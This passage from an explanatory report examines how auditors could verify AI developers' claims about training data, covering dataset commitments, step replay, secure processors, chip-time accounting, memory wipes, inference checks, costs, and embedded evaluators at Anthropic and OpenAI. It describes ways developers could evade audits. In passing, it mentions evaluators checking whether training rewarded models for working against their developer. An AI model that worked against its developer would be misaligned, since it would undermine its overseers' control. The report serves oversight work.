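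Claims about quantity are much cheaper to check than claims about content. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of its training steps would use documents missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would find at least one such step with 99 percent probability. If it used only 10 percent more data, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verifying a limit on computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000. They expect that finding forbidden material hidden within the committed dataset would take closer to 500 complete proofs and cost about $7 million.

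### How solid are the estimates?

The proposal estimates that its requirements during training would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run, and that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029.

The largest part of the overhead comes from making the GPUs produce exactly repeatable results. In tests of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, this caused a slowdown of 1.6 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent for texts of 8,192. Applying these figures to a model almost 60 times larger is an extrapolation. Large runs often split layers among several GPUs in a server, and the existing repeatable methods for combining their results reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64 to 89 percent. The team thinks new software could avoid most of this loss.

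Hashing the intermediate results is estimated to add another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The test version added 1.6 to 3.3 percent, so the estimate depends on improvements that nobody has made yet.

Hardware faults also make exact repeatability harder. GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A developer could therefore fail a check without cheating, or try to blame a deliberate change on a fault.

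The proposal doesn't yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many leading models;
- reinforcement learning;
- training spread over several data centres;
- traffic between GPUs inside a single server, which the network taps can't see.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the proof of backpropagation the riskiest. If it turned out to be impractical, they would have to redesign the system. In one passage, they write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights. This is wrong if taken literally, because *zkDL* did it for 10 million weights in 2023. Their detailed list makes the narrower claim that nobody has done it for a full language model using the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform. That claim is consistent with *zkDL*,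 which used integers and a much simpler kind of network, and with VeriLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

### Secure processors

Hardware attestation avoids most of this mathematics. A secure processor runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It can also sign statements with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. For training, it could work like this:

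1. The chip loads the training program and hashes it.
2. The program reads the dataset, checks it against the published Merkle root and trains the model.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash, the Merkle root, the settings and the hash of the final weights.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the program's hash with that of code the auditor has inspected.

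Birch could sign a false provenance record with Sigstore because it controlled both the record and the signing. A secure processor would sign a statement linking Birch's weights to the example corpus only if the approved program had produced the weights from that corpus. Like a complete zero-knowledge proof, the statement would cover every step. It would also apply to ordinary floating-point training.

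In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip well and protect its keys, and trust that the developer, which has the machine in its own building, hasn't broken into it. Namazi and colleagues point out that secure processors remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A stolen signing key would be especially damaging, because the thief could sign statements about training that never took place.

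The signature covers only the parts of the training run that happen inside the protected area. In the optional hardware version of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, an Intel or ARM secure processor runs the software that selects the batches and prepares the material for the proofs. When this software starts, the chip signs its hash and the main training settings. The gradients and other intermediate results normally stay outside the protected area. The signature therefore shows that the developer used unmodified software to choose the data, and the zero-knowledge proof has to show that the weight updates were correct.

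The program in *Training Witnesses*, which fingerprints the weights at every step, needs this kind of protection. Its slowdown of up to 19 percent was measured on working software, while the 2 to 10 percent for the zero-knowledge proposal is an estimate.

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, so a signature from one chip isn't enough. All the processors and the connections between them have to be secure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues considered using Nvidia's existing security features to hash the traffic between GPUs inside a server, but concluded that these features offer neither the access nor the speed needed.

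One proposal for traffic between servers is to use programmable network cards with signed software as a temporary substitute for the auditor's own taps. Companies could install these cards in existing data centres, but auditors would have to trust the cards' manufacturer. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card is also too slow for fast connections. By the proposal's figures, it can hash about 10 gigabytes per second, while a tap on a fast connection has to handle at least 50.

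Trust in manufacturers matters most for agreements between governments. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and a government may not accept signatures from hardware that a rival's industry designed. Chips built for verification, with designs every side could inspect, might solve this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing, certifying and installing verification chips would take six to ten years, and that agreeing on an open design internationally would take longer.

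## Can an audit show that no other data was used?

Exclusivity is the hardest of the four claims to check. Only a document that the developer trained on but left out of the declared dataset could disprove it. An auditor could open every document in the Merkle tree without finding one, because everything in the tree is declared. Exclusion proofs don't help either, because they only show that a document isn't in the tree, which is true of every undeclared document whether or not the developer trained on it.

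Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declaration is correct and also whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction in working out how governments could check one another's AI projects. Opening documents and replaying declared steps mostly test whether a declaration is correct. To test whether it is complete, an auditor has to show that the declared data explains all of the change in the weights, or all of the work that the developer's chips did, leaving no room for anything else.

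### The data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national public trust that would collect text and images from the web and license them to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The money could support artists and others whose work the models learned from. The trust would have bargaining power only if companies trained on nothing else, but banning them from collecting web data themselves seemed infeasible. Companies would instead promise by contract to use only the trust's data. The trust would check that a company had trained on this data, that it had used no other dataset, and that the model it offered to customers was the one the trust had checked.

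The trust would check that a company used the trust's data by hiding pairs of inputs and outputs in it and later testing whether the model had learned them. Chan and colleagues did not know whether anyone could design pairs that are hard to find, that a model learns in one pass, and that don't make it worse. Even pairs that met these conditions would show only that the company used the trust's data, not that it used nothing else, since a model trained on scraped text as well would also learn them. The trust could also compare the amount of data a company requested with the quality of its model, because quality rises fairly predictably with data and computation. A model that is better than expected might have been trained on other data, but it might also be the result of better training methods.

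For exclusivity, the proposal relies on proof of learning, including its unsolved problem of choosing which intervals to replay.

The trust is in a much better position than most auditors because, like the client in a storage audit, it prepares the data itself. It knows where every document came from and doesn't have to rely on the developer's labels. But it still can't be sure that the developer added no other data.

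### Where can undeclared data enter?

If a run starts from the weights of an earlier model, everything that model learned can influence the new one. Proof of learning includes a statistical test of whether the declared starting weights look random. Computing the random seed from the dataset also leaves the developer very little choice of starting weights. The auditor still has to replay the first training interval to check that these weights lead to the first checkpoint. Many developers openly start from an existing model, in which case a claim that no other data was used also requires evidence about the older model's training, and this evidence doesn't exist for most public models.

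A developer can add undeclared documents during the training run. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the memorisation test missed such additions but replay exposed them, so a developer could still hide them in intervals that nobody replays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that it may be impossible to know that a transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the weights.

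The training program is another possible source, because code can contain information taken from other data. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors accept only programs with the standard structure of training:

```
gradient    = effect of each weight on the loss for the declared batch
new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)
```

Here u is the rule that turns gradients into an update. The auditor could require the code for u to be shorter than, say, 10,000 characters, which would leave little space for hidden data. The auditor would still have to examine the code that calculates the loss.

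Most developers fine-tune the model after the main training run. The auditor can require a transcript for each stage, check that each stage starts from the previous stage's final weights, and compare the hash of the last stage's final weights with that of the released model. Any undeclared training after the last stage would make the two hashes differ.

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because much of the data is generated during training. Baker and colleagues think auditors might instead check how the developer generated it. The scores the model learns from, whether from people or another model, also carry outside information, so the auditor would have to treat them as training data too.

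A developer can truthfully claim that it trained a model only on its committed dataset and still benefit from other data, if the dataset includes text written by another model. That other model may have been trained on pirated books, and some of what it learned from them can reach the new model through the text.

Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer to trace a sample of its documents to their origins. For each document, the developer could give its position in a public dataset, name the third party that supplied it, or produce the program that generated it. If a model wrote the document, the auditor would also need that model's training record, and the record of any model that wrote text used to train it. Often, one of these models will belong to a company that refuses to open its records. So much of the web is now AI-written that a developer using recent web pages can hardly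 claim that its data contains nothing from other models.

### Accounting for computation

Training on extra data takes extra computation, which is easier to measure than data. As Baker and colleagues point out, large-scale computation needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a dataset takes up very little space. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computation among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. It also lists the provenance of training data, which seems optimistic because no instrument measures data use the way a meter measures electricity.

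*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes weight snapshots in which each chip, at random moments, would save a hash of the part of the model's weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. A register would track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer couldn't keep any out of the sample. Even a single hash that couldn't be traced to a declared training run would be evidence of an undeclared run.

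Larger training runs take fewer inspections to catch. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each saves a hash every ten days on average. To enforce a limit equal to the computation used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year. This would give them a 90 percent chance of catching a run twice that size within 30 days of its end. If the limit were about 30 times higher, 771 inspections a year would be enough. The plan doesn't cover small training runs, including most fine-tuning, or chips that aren't in the register.

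Baker and colleagues describe a method based on totals. The auditor calculates how long the declared training should have taken and compares this with how long the chips were active:

```
                               declared operations
explained chip-hours = -------------------------------------------
                       peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation
```

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculations, and it is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data. The auditor can calculate the declared operations from the model's size and the number of tokens, and can measure the active chip-hours with electricity meters on the servers.

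### What could 5 percent of the chip time hide?

Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 100 billion weights on the example corpus, going through the data once. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

```
6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^24 operations
```

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second can do 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. At 40 percent utilisation, the declared run would take about 4.17 million chip-hours. The meters recorded 4.39 million, or about 91 days on 2,000 chips. The remaining 220,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent of the total, are unexplained.

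That is enough for about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. The developer could also have used this time to train its declared model on another 530 billion tokens. Much smaller amounts of data could matter:

| Undeclared data | Tokens | Chip-hours | Share of all chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as fits into the gap | 530 billion | 220,000 | 5 percent |
| Books3 | 25 billion | 10,000 | 0.23 percent |
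| A gigabyte of dangerous biology papers | 250 million | 104 | 0.002 percent |

The auditor would have to account for almost 99.8 percent of the chip time to rule out Books3 this way. Training on the biology papers would take only about three minutes on the 2,000 chips.

The gap may also have an innocent explanation. If utilisation was 38 percent, the declared run accounts for all 4.39 million chip-hours. An error in the other direction could hide undeclared training. If the meters had shown only the expected 4.17 million chip-hours but the developer had reached 42 percent utilisation, it would have had almost 200,000 chip-hours to spare.

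Baker and colleagues therefore advise auditors to assume high utilisation, even though this makes some honest developers look suspicious. Utilisation varies from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task, hardware and software, and is often around 50 percent in training. An auditor could narrow the estimate by examining how power use changes over time. Baker and colleagues still expect such measurements to be useful mainly where a small amount of undeclared computation would not matter much.

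An auditor who found a 5 percent gap would first ask the developer to explain it. Failed runs, small experiments and tests of checkpoints all use chip time, and the auditor can demand records of them and replay a sample. If the explanation isn't convincing, the auditor can replay more of the main run or question the staff who worked on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya doesn't expect totals alone to stop secret AI development and argues that auditors need evidence of every task the chips perform.

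Accounting for chip time does help against a developer that would pay for a second training run to get past proof of learning. If the auditor can explain nearly all the chip time, the developer can't have done a second run of that size on the same chips.

A developer could still have used chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Meters can't detect these chips, but employees might reveal them. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and some employees would probably know if a project of that size had used a secret dataset. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and regular interviews with staff, though they note that fewer people may be involved as AI takes over more of the work.

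### Proofs of secure erasure

A storage proof shows that a server has a certain file, but not what else it has. A proof of secure erasure tests for other data by using a file as large as the device's memory. Suppose a device has room for ten numbers. The auditor sends it ten random numbers and later asks repeatedly for one of them, chosen at random each time. If the device has kept one old number, it has room for only nine of the new ones, and it can't compress them because they are random. Each request then has a 10 percent chance of revealing that a number is missing, and 44 requests have a 99 percent chance. The auditor has to know how much memory the device has and prevent it from getting help from other devices.

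Several people have proposed this for AI. Baker and colleagues suggest sending a computer cluster enough data to fill its memory and checking that it can return the data. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* mentions a "memory exhaustion" idea, and Cankaya lists memory wiping as an extra defence.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a version for AI servers and the first experiments with it. Sending random data to fill a whole rack of servers, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a fast connection. The auditor therefore sends a short seed, and the servers use it to compute the data themselves. This means that a server could delete some of the data and recompute it when asked. To prevent this, every value that the auditor might request depends on a long series of earlier hashes, and the server has to answer within a millisecond. In that time, the processor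 in the tests could compute about 40,900 hashes, but recomputing a deleted value would take at least 65,536.

samdorey estimates from these tests that wiping the working memory of one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. The developer also has to wipe everything at once, since data could otherwise survive by moving between parts of the system.

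To support an exclusivity claim, the developer could wipe the cluster just before training and then load only the committed dataset, the starting weights and the approved code. If network taps recorded everything that entered the cluster from then on, the auditor could search those recordings for undeclared data instead of having to rule out data that could be anywhere, at least for training on that cluster.

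samdorey thinks the unwiped part, which holds things like the operating system and drivers, can be kept below a gibibyte, but even a tenth of that could hold about 25,000 documents the size of those in the example corpus. If a gigabyte of data survived elsewhere in a 500-terabyte rack, it would take up one part in 500,000, so the auditor would have to check about 2.3 million random positions for a 99 percent chance of finding it.

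### Is the model that customers use the one the auditor checked?

A developer could pass an audit and then offer customers a different model. If an outside company runs the model, Chan and colleagues suggest giving that company the hash of the audited weights, so that it can refuse to run any others. If the developer uses its own computers, the trust could send the model unusual secret questions and compare its predictions with those of the audited weights. But if only the developer has those weights, Chan and colleagues see little the trust could do.

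A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without revealing the weights, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, this makes the model slower by several orders of magnitude. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a much faster check that combines a Merkle tree with sampling. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the activations of units in the layer before. The check works as follows:

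1. When training ends, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. An auditor asks the model a question. The developer's server returns the answer and a Merkle root for all the activations it computed along the way.
3. The auditor picks a random unit in the last layer, then a random unit that feeds into it, and so on back to the question.
4. For each unit on this path, the server reveals the weights and activations that feed into it, with inclusion proofs. The auditor recalculates the unit's activation and compares it with the committed one.

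Suppose a unit receives the activations 3 and 4, and its committed weights are 2 and −1. Its activation should be 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the server runs a different model whose first weight is 2.5, it will compute 3.5 and fail the check.

The auditor follows a whole path because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the later layers. An auditor who checked a single random unit would often pick one in an early layer and find nothing wrong.

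Anchuri and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The check caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. It added milliseconds of work for the server, whereas an earlier zero-knowledge system took about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion weights. One possible use they mention is proving that the model people are using is the one certified as trained on legal data.

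However, Anchuri and colleagues' security argument covers only substitutes whose answers differ substantially from those of the audited model. To hide some extra training data, a developer might fine-tune the audited model a little more on that data and offer the result, which could answer most questions almost identically. Anchuri and colleagues also leave open how to protect language models against a server that manipulates its activations or answers in more sophisticated ways. The check also reveals some of the weights, so a developer might allow only a trusted auditor to run it.

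Re-running whole answers would be a stricter test. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a system in which the auditor picks thousands of the model's outputs every day for a secure computer inside the data centre to recompute. Baker and colleagues think developers can make a model's answers exactly repeatable, for example by using integer arithmetic and recording all random choices. If the secure computer used the audited weights and compared activations as well as text, even light fine-tuning should cause a mismatch. If a different model had written one answer in a thousand, about 4,600 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of its answers.

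## What would an audit of a large training run cost, and who could carry it out?

Replaying a whole training run costs about as much as the run itself, so an affordable audit has to combine cheap checks with a small amount of replay. As an example, take a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that a developer trained once on the example corpus. The prices are round assumptions:

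- Training takes six operations per weight per token, or 2.43 × 10^25 in all.
- Each GPU has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40 percent utilisation and costs $2 an hour. The run then takes 16.9 million GPU-hours and costs about $34 million.
- The developer uses 16,384 GPUs, so the run lasts 43 days. It has one million steps of 10 million tokens each, twice as many steps as the earlier example run and half as much text in each.
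- Storage costs $10 per terabyte per month, and a processor core costs 5 cents an hour.
- A human reviewer costs $50 an hour and reads one document a minute.

The $34 million covers only GPU time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for runs like Llama 3.1 405B's, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At the same cost per operation, the example run would cost $38 million to $77 million.

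### Committing and sampling

A processor core that hashes 1 gigabyte per second can process the 40-terabyte corpus in about 11 hours, for about 55 cents. The Merkle tree contains about 20 billion hashes, half for the documents and half for the levels above. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes and cost $6.40 a month to store.

The developer can save most of that space by keeping only the upper levels of the tree. If each of the lowest stored hashes covers 1,024 documents, the tree shrinks to about 0.6 gigabytes. To open a document, the developer must then rehash its whole group, which takes a few milliseconds.

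Opening 460 documents with their inclusion proofs means sending about 2.3 megabytes. Paying people to read them costs about $380, far more than the hashing does. Reading the 18,445 documents needed to estimate a share to within one percentage point costs about $15,000, and reading 4.6 million costs $3.8 million. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, an AI model could read the 4.6 million for about $4,600, but the auditor would have to find out how many forbidden documents the model misses. If the auditor used the two-step filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, people would read only the 43,000 or so documents it flagged, for about $36,000.

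### Replaying segments or single steps

The link to the weights costs much more. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and falsified ten of the 1,000 segments between them. If the auditor replays a random share s of the segments, the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − s)^10. To get this down to 5 percent, the auditor has to replay about 26 percent of the run:

```
(1 − 0.26)^10 = 0.74^10 ≈ 0.049
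```

That takes 4.4 million GPU-hours and costs $8.8 million.

An audit costs much less if the auditor can check single steps. If 1 percent of the million steps are false, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one false step. Replaying those 460 steps takes about 0.05 percent of the original computation and costs about $16,000. Auditing by segment also takes a few hundred checks when 1 percent of the training is false, but each check requires replaying 1,000 steps.

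Checking single steps works badly against a developer that falsified very few of them. If ten false steps were in ten different segments, an exact replay of 26 percent of the segments would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one, while checking a sample of 460 single steps would have less than a 0.5 percent chance. The gigabyte of dangerous biology papers would fill only 25 steps. The auditor would have to check about 17 percent of all steps, at a cost of $5.7 million, to have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those 25.

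### Storage against replay

To check a step, the auditor needs the state of the training run just before it. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies from every step would take up 810 petabytes. Storing them for a year would cost $97 million, almost three times as much as training the model. The developer would also have to write 810 gigabytes to disk every 3.7 seconds.

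Xia and colleagues point out that for an exact replay, a checkpoint must also include the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the running averages of past gradients that the training program uses to calculate each update. If the developer keeps two such averages for every weight and stores all three values as four-byte numbers, a full checkpoint takes up about 4.9 terabytes.

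Exactly repeatable training lets the developer save far fewer checkpoints and recreate any other state from the nearest earlier one. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, that means repeating about 50 steps on average. For an audit of 460 random steps, with full checkpoints kept for a year, the costs are:

| Steps between checkpoints | Data stored | Storage cost | Share of the run repeated | Replay cost |
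|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,860 petabytes | $583 million | 0.05 percent | $16,000 |
| 10 | 486 petabytes | $58 million | 0.25 percent | $85,000 |
| 100 | 49 petabytes | $5.8 million | 2.3 percent | $0.8 million |
| 1,000 | 4.9 petabytes | $0.6 million | 20 percent | $6.7 million |

The total is lowest with about 300 steps between checkpoints, when storage costs $1.9 million and replay costs $2.2 million.

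The developer can do most of this replay itself. During training, it publishes a hash of the state after every step, which adds up to only 32 megabytes for the whole run. In the audit, it recreates the state before each sampled step on its own cluster. The auditor checks this state against the published hash, replays one step and compares the result with the next hash. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, recreating the states for all 460 sampled steps would take the original 16,384 GPUs about a day. An auditor with 128 GPUs would need about four months to do the same work, but could replay just the sampled steps in two and a half days. If the auditor can afford the longer replay, it would also detect any false step between a checkpoint and the sampled step.

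Drawing the sample during training saves more storage. The developer saves a checkpoint, trains for 100 steps and publishes their hashes. A public random value then determines whether the auditor will check any of those steps, and if not, the developer deletes the checkpoint. The developer stores about 460 checkpoints instead of 10,000, for about $270,000 a year, which brings the total with replay to roughly $1 million. The rules would have to cover crashes, though, because a developer whose false step was drawn could pretend that the cluster had failed, go back to an earlier checkpoint and train that stretch again honestly.

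Recreated states are useful only if they match the originals to the last bit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning that also recreates states from widely spaced checkpoints. On some chips, some model layers use operations with no exactly repeatable version, so AFTUNE saves fewer checkpoints only for the layers that do repeat exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that repeatable training and hashing add an overhead of 2 to 10 percent, which would be $0.7 million to $3.4 million for the example run.

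### Hardware, staff and old records

An auditor needs at least 61 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one full checkpoint, and the calculations on those GPUs have to match the original cluster's. Donaghy and colleagues found that calculations can differ for reasons other than the order of addition. Different types of chip produce different random numbers from the same seed, and some chips replace very small numbers with zero while others keep them. Their software removes these differences, but their model has only about 1/250 as many weights as the one in this example.

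If a dispute begins years after training, an auditor may also be unable to get the original chips. Xia and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. This could help, though an ordinary processor would take far longer.

The developer also has to keep its records. The corpus costs $4,800 a year to store, and 100 full checkpoints from different points in the run cost $58,000. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that regulators often require companies to keep records that prove compliance, such as financial transaction records. But if a court orders the developer to destroy pirated books in its training data, nobody can replay the training steps that used them.

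A complete audit that the developer prepared for before training might cost:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hashing the corpus and storing the tree for a year | Under $100 |
| Reading 18,445 random documents and 43,000 flagged ones | $51,000 |
| Memorisation tests, at 1.3 percent of the run | $0.45 million |
| Repeatable training and hashing | $0.7 million to $3.4 million |
| Storing and replaying 460 steps drawn during training | $1 million |
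| Five auditors for three months, at $20,000 each per month | $0.3 million |
| Keeping the corpus and 100 checkpoints for ten years | $0.6 million |
| **Total** | **About $3 million to $6 million** |

An audit would cost 9 to 17 percent as much as the GPU time for training. The developer would bear most of this cost, through slower training, storage and the use of its own cluster. If the developer had already trained the model without preparing for an audit, the auditor would have to replay whole segments of the training run and allow for some mismatches. This would require the developer to still have the checkpoints.

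### Keeping the data and weights secret

An auditor who replayed 460 steps would see 4.6 million documents, or 0.05 percent of the corpus. One who replayed 26 percent of the run would see about 2.6 billion. In either case, the auditor would also handle complete copies of the weights, and anyone who stole a copy could run the model without paying to train it.

Choi and colleagues suggest using a neutral offline cluster, which would limit what the auditor can take away. The developer would deliver the sampled documents and states, the cluster would replay the training steps, and the auditor would leave with only a list of which steps matched. The 460 states come to 2.2 petabytes and would take about 62 hours to copy at 10 gigabytes per second. Afterwards, the developer could demand a memory wipe like the one samdorey tested. But the model's weights would have to leave the developer's building,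 and developers guard weights more closely than almost anything else.

Secure processors let the developer keep everything on site. AFTUNE uses one to compare recreated states with their hashes, so an auditor who trusts the manufacturer could accept the chip's signed result without seeing the data. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust, but no existing system can handle a run of this size.

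Auditors who work inside the company can start with existing technology. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that physical controls in a developer's offices protect sensitive systems better than remote access does. They acknowledge that visiting evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Their remedies include supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take home, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept inspectors on site.

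### May today's embedded evaluators examine training data?

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company considers training information too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may therefore see information about training, but their job is to assess risks, which doesn't require establishing exactly which documents Anthropic used for training.

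OpenAI named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) allows access to "training and evaluation data" where an evaluation needs it. Apollo will receive "relevant training data", partly to find out whether training rewarded models for working against their developer. METR will sample the model's attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

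Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower access. For six weeks, Transluce staff may examine a handful of models, some of OpenAI's alignment tests, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

Some embedded evaluators may thus examine some training data. However, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they are not meant to check claims about the dataset. Charnock and colleagues also omit such claims from the three areas they want every embedded assessment to cover: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security restrictions on those agents, and model alignment.

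Limits on talking to staff would badly hurt an audit of training data, because an employee may be the only source who can reveal an undeclared folder of books. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

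Companies also influence what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions. A data audit's result should be easier to publish, because the auditor could release just the Merkle root, the random value that selected the steps, and the number of steps that matched. Readers could confirm that nobody had manipulated the selection of steps, but they would still have to trust the auditor's account of the replay.

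### Who else could do it?

A national regulator has the strongest legal position, because it can demand records and punish a developer that falsifies them. It would still need people who can operate a training cluster, and others who can judge whether a document is dangerous or properly licensed. Charnock and colleagues expect broad assessments to require several organisations to work together. An Illinois law, SB 315, already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the audit concerns their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

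For an agreement between governments, the auditor would probably be an international body or a team from another party to the agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* requires the checks in this case to withstand a government's own hackers. Inspectors who replayed training on the developer's cluster would rely on machines and software that the inspected side controls, so they could repeat some of the sampled steps on a neutral cluster to check the results.

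Private auditors have to be independent of the companies they inspect. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, and its own evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. A nonprofit could perhaps find $16,000 to replay 460 steps, but not the millions needed for the rest of the audit. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

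The table compares the main methods, with costs for the example run unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Claim it supports | Cost | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage audit | The developer still has the dataset | A few dollars | None to the documents | An honest party prepared the file |
| Merkle root with random openings | Composition of the declared dataset | Under $100, plus $15,000 for reading | 18,445 documents | The developer trained on this dataset |
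| Canaries | Inclusion of marked documents | Low for the data's owner | The model's predictions | The trace survives cleaning and later training |
| Memorisation tests | Inclusion of most of the declared data, in the declared order | $0.45 million | All checkpoints and 1 percent of the documents | Large models behave like the small ones tested |
| Replay of 26 percent of segments | Inclusion, and exclusivity if at least 1 percent of segments are false | $8.8 million | Checkpoints, documents and similar hardware | The tolerance leaves little room for cheating |
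| Replay of 460 single steps | Inclusion, and exclusivity if at least 1 percent of steps are false | $1 million, plus $0.7 million to $3.4 million for repeatable training | Sampled states and documents, and matching hardware | The developer prepared before training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps | The same, without revealing documents | $0.3 million to $7 million, estimated for a $100 million run | Network taps | Someone can build the system, and the taps are honest |
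| Secure processors | Inclusion and exclusivity for the whole run | Unknown at this scale | Signed statements from every chip | Nobody has broken into the chips or stolen their keys |
| Accounting for chip time | Absence of large undeclared training runs | Meters and staff time | Power data and records of all chip use | The auditor knows about every chip |
| Auditors inside the company | Exclusivity, through staff and internal records | $0.3 million for five people for three months | Offices, employees and files | Employees can speak freely |
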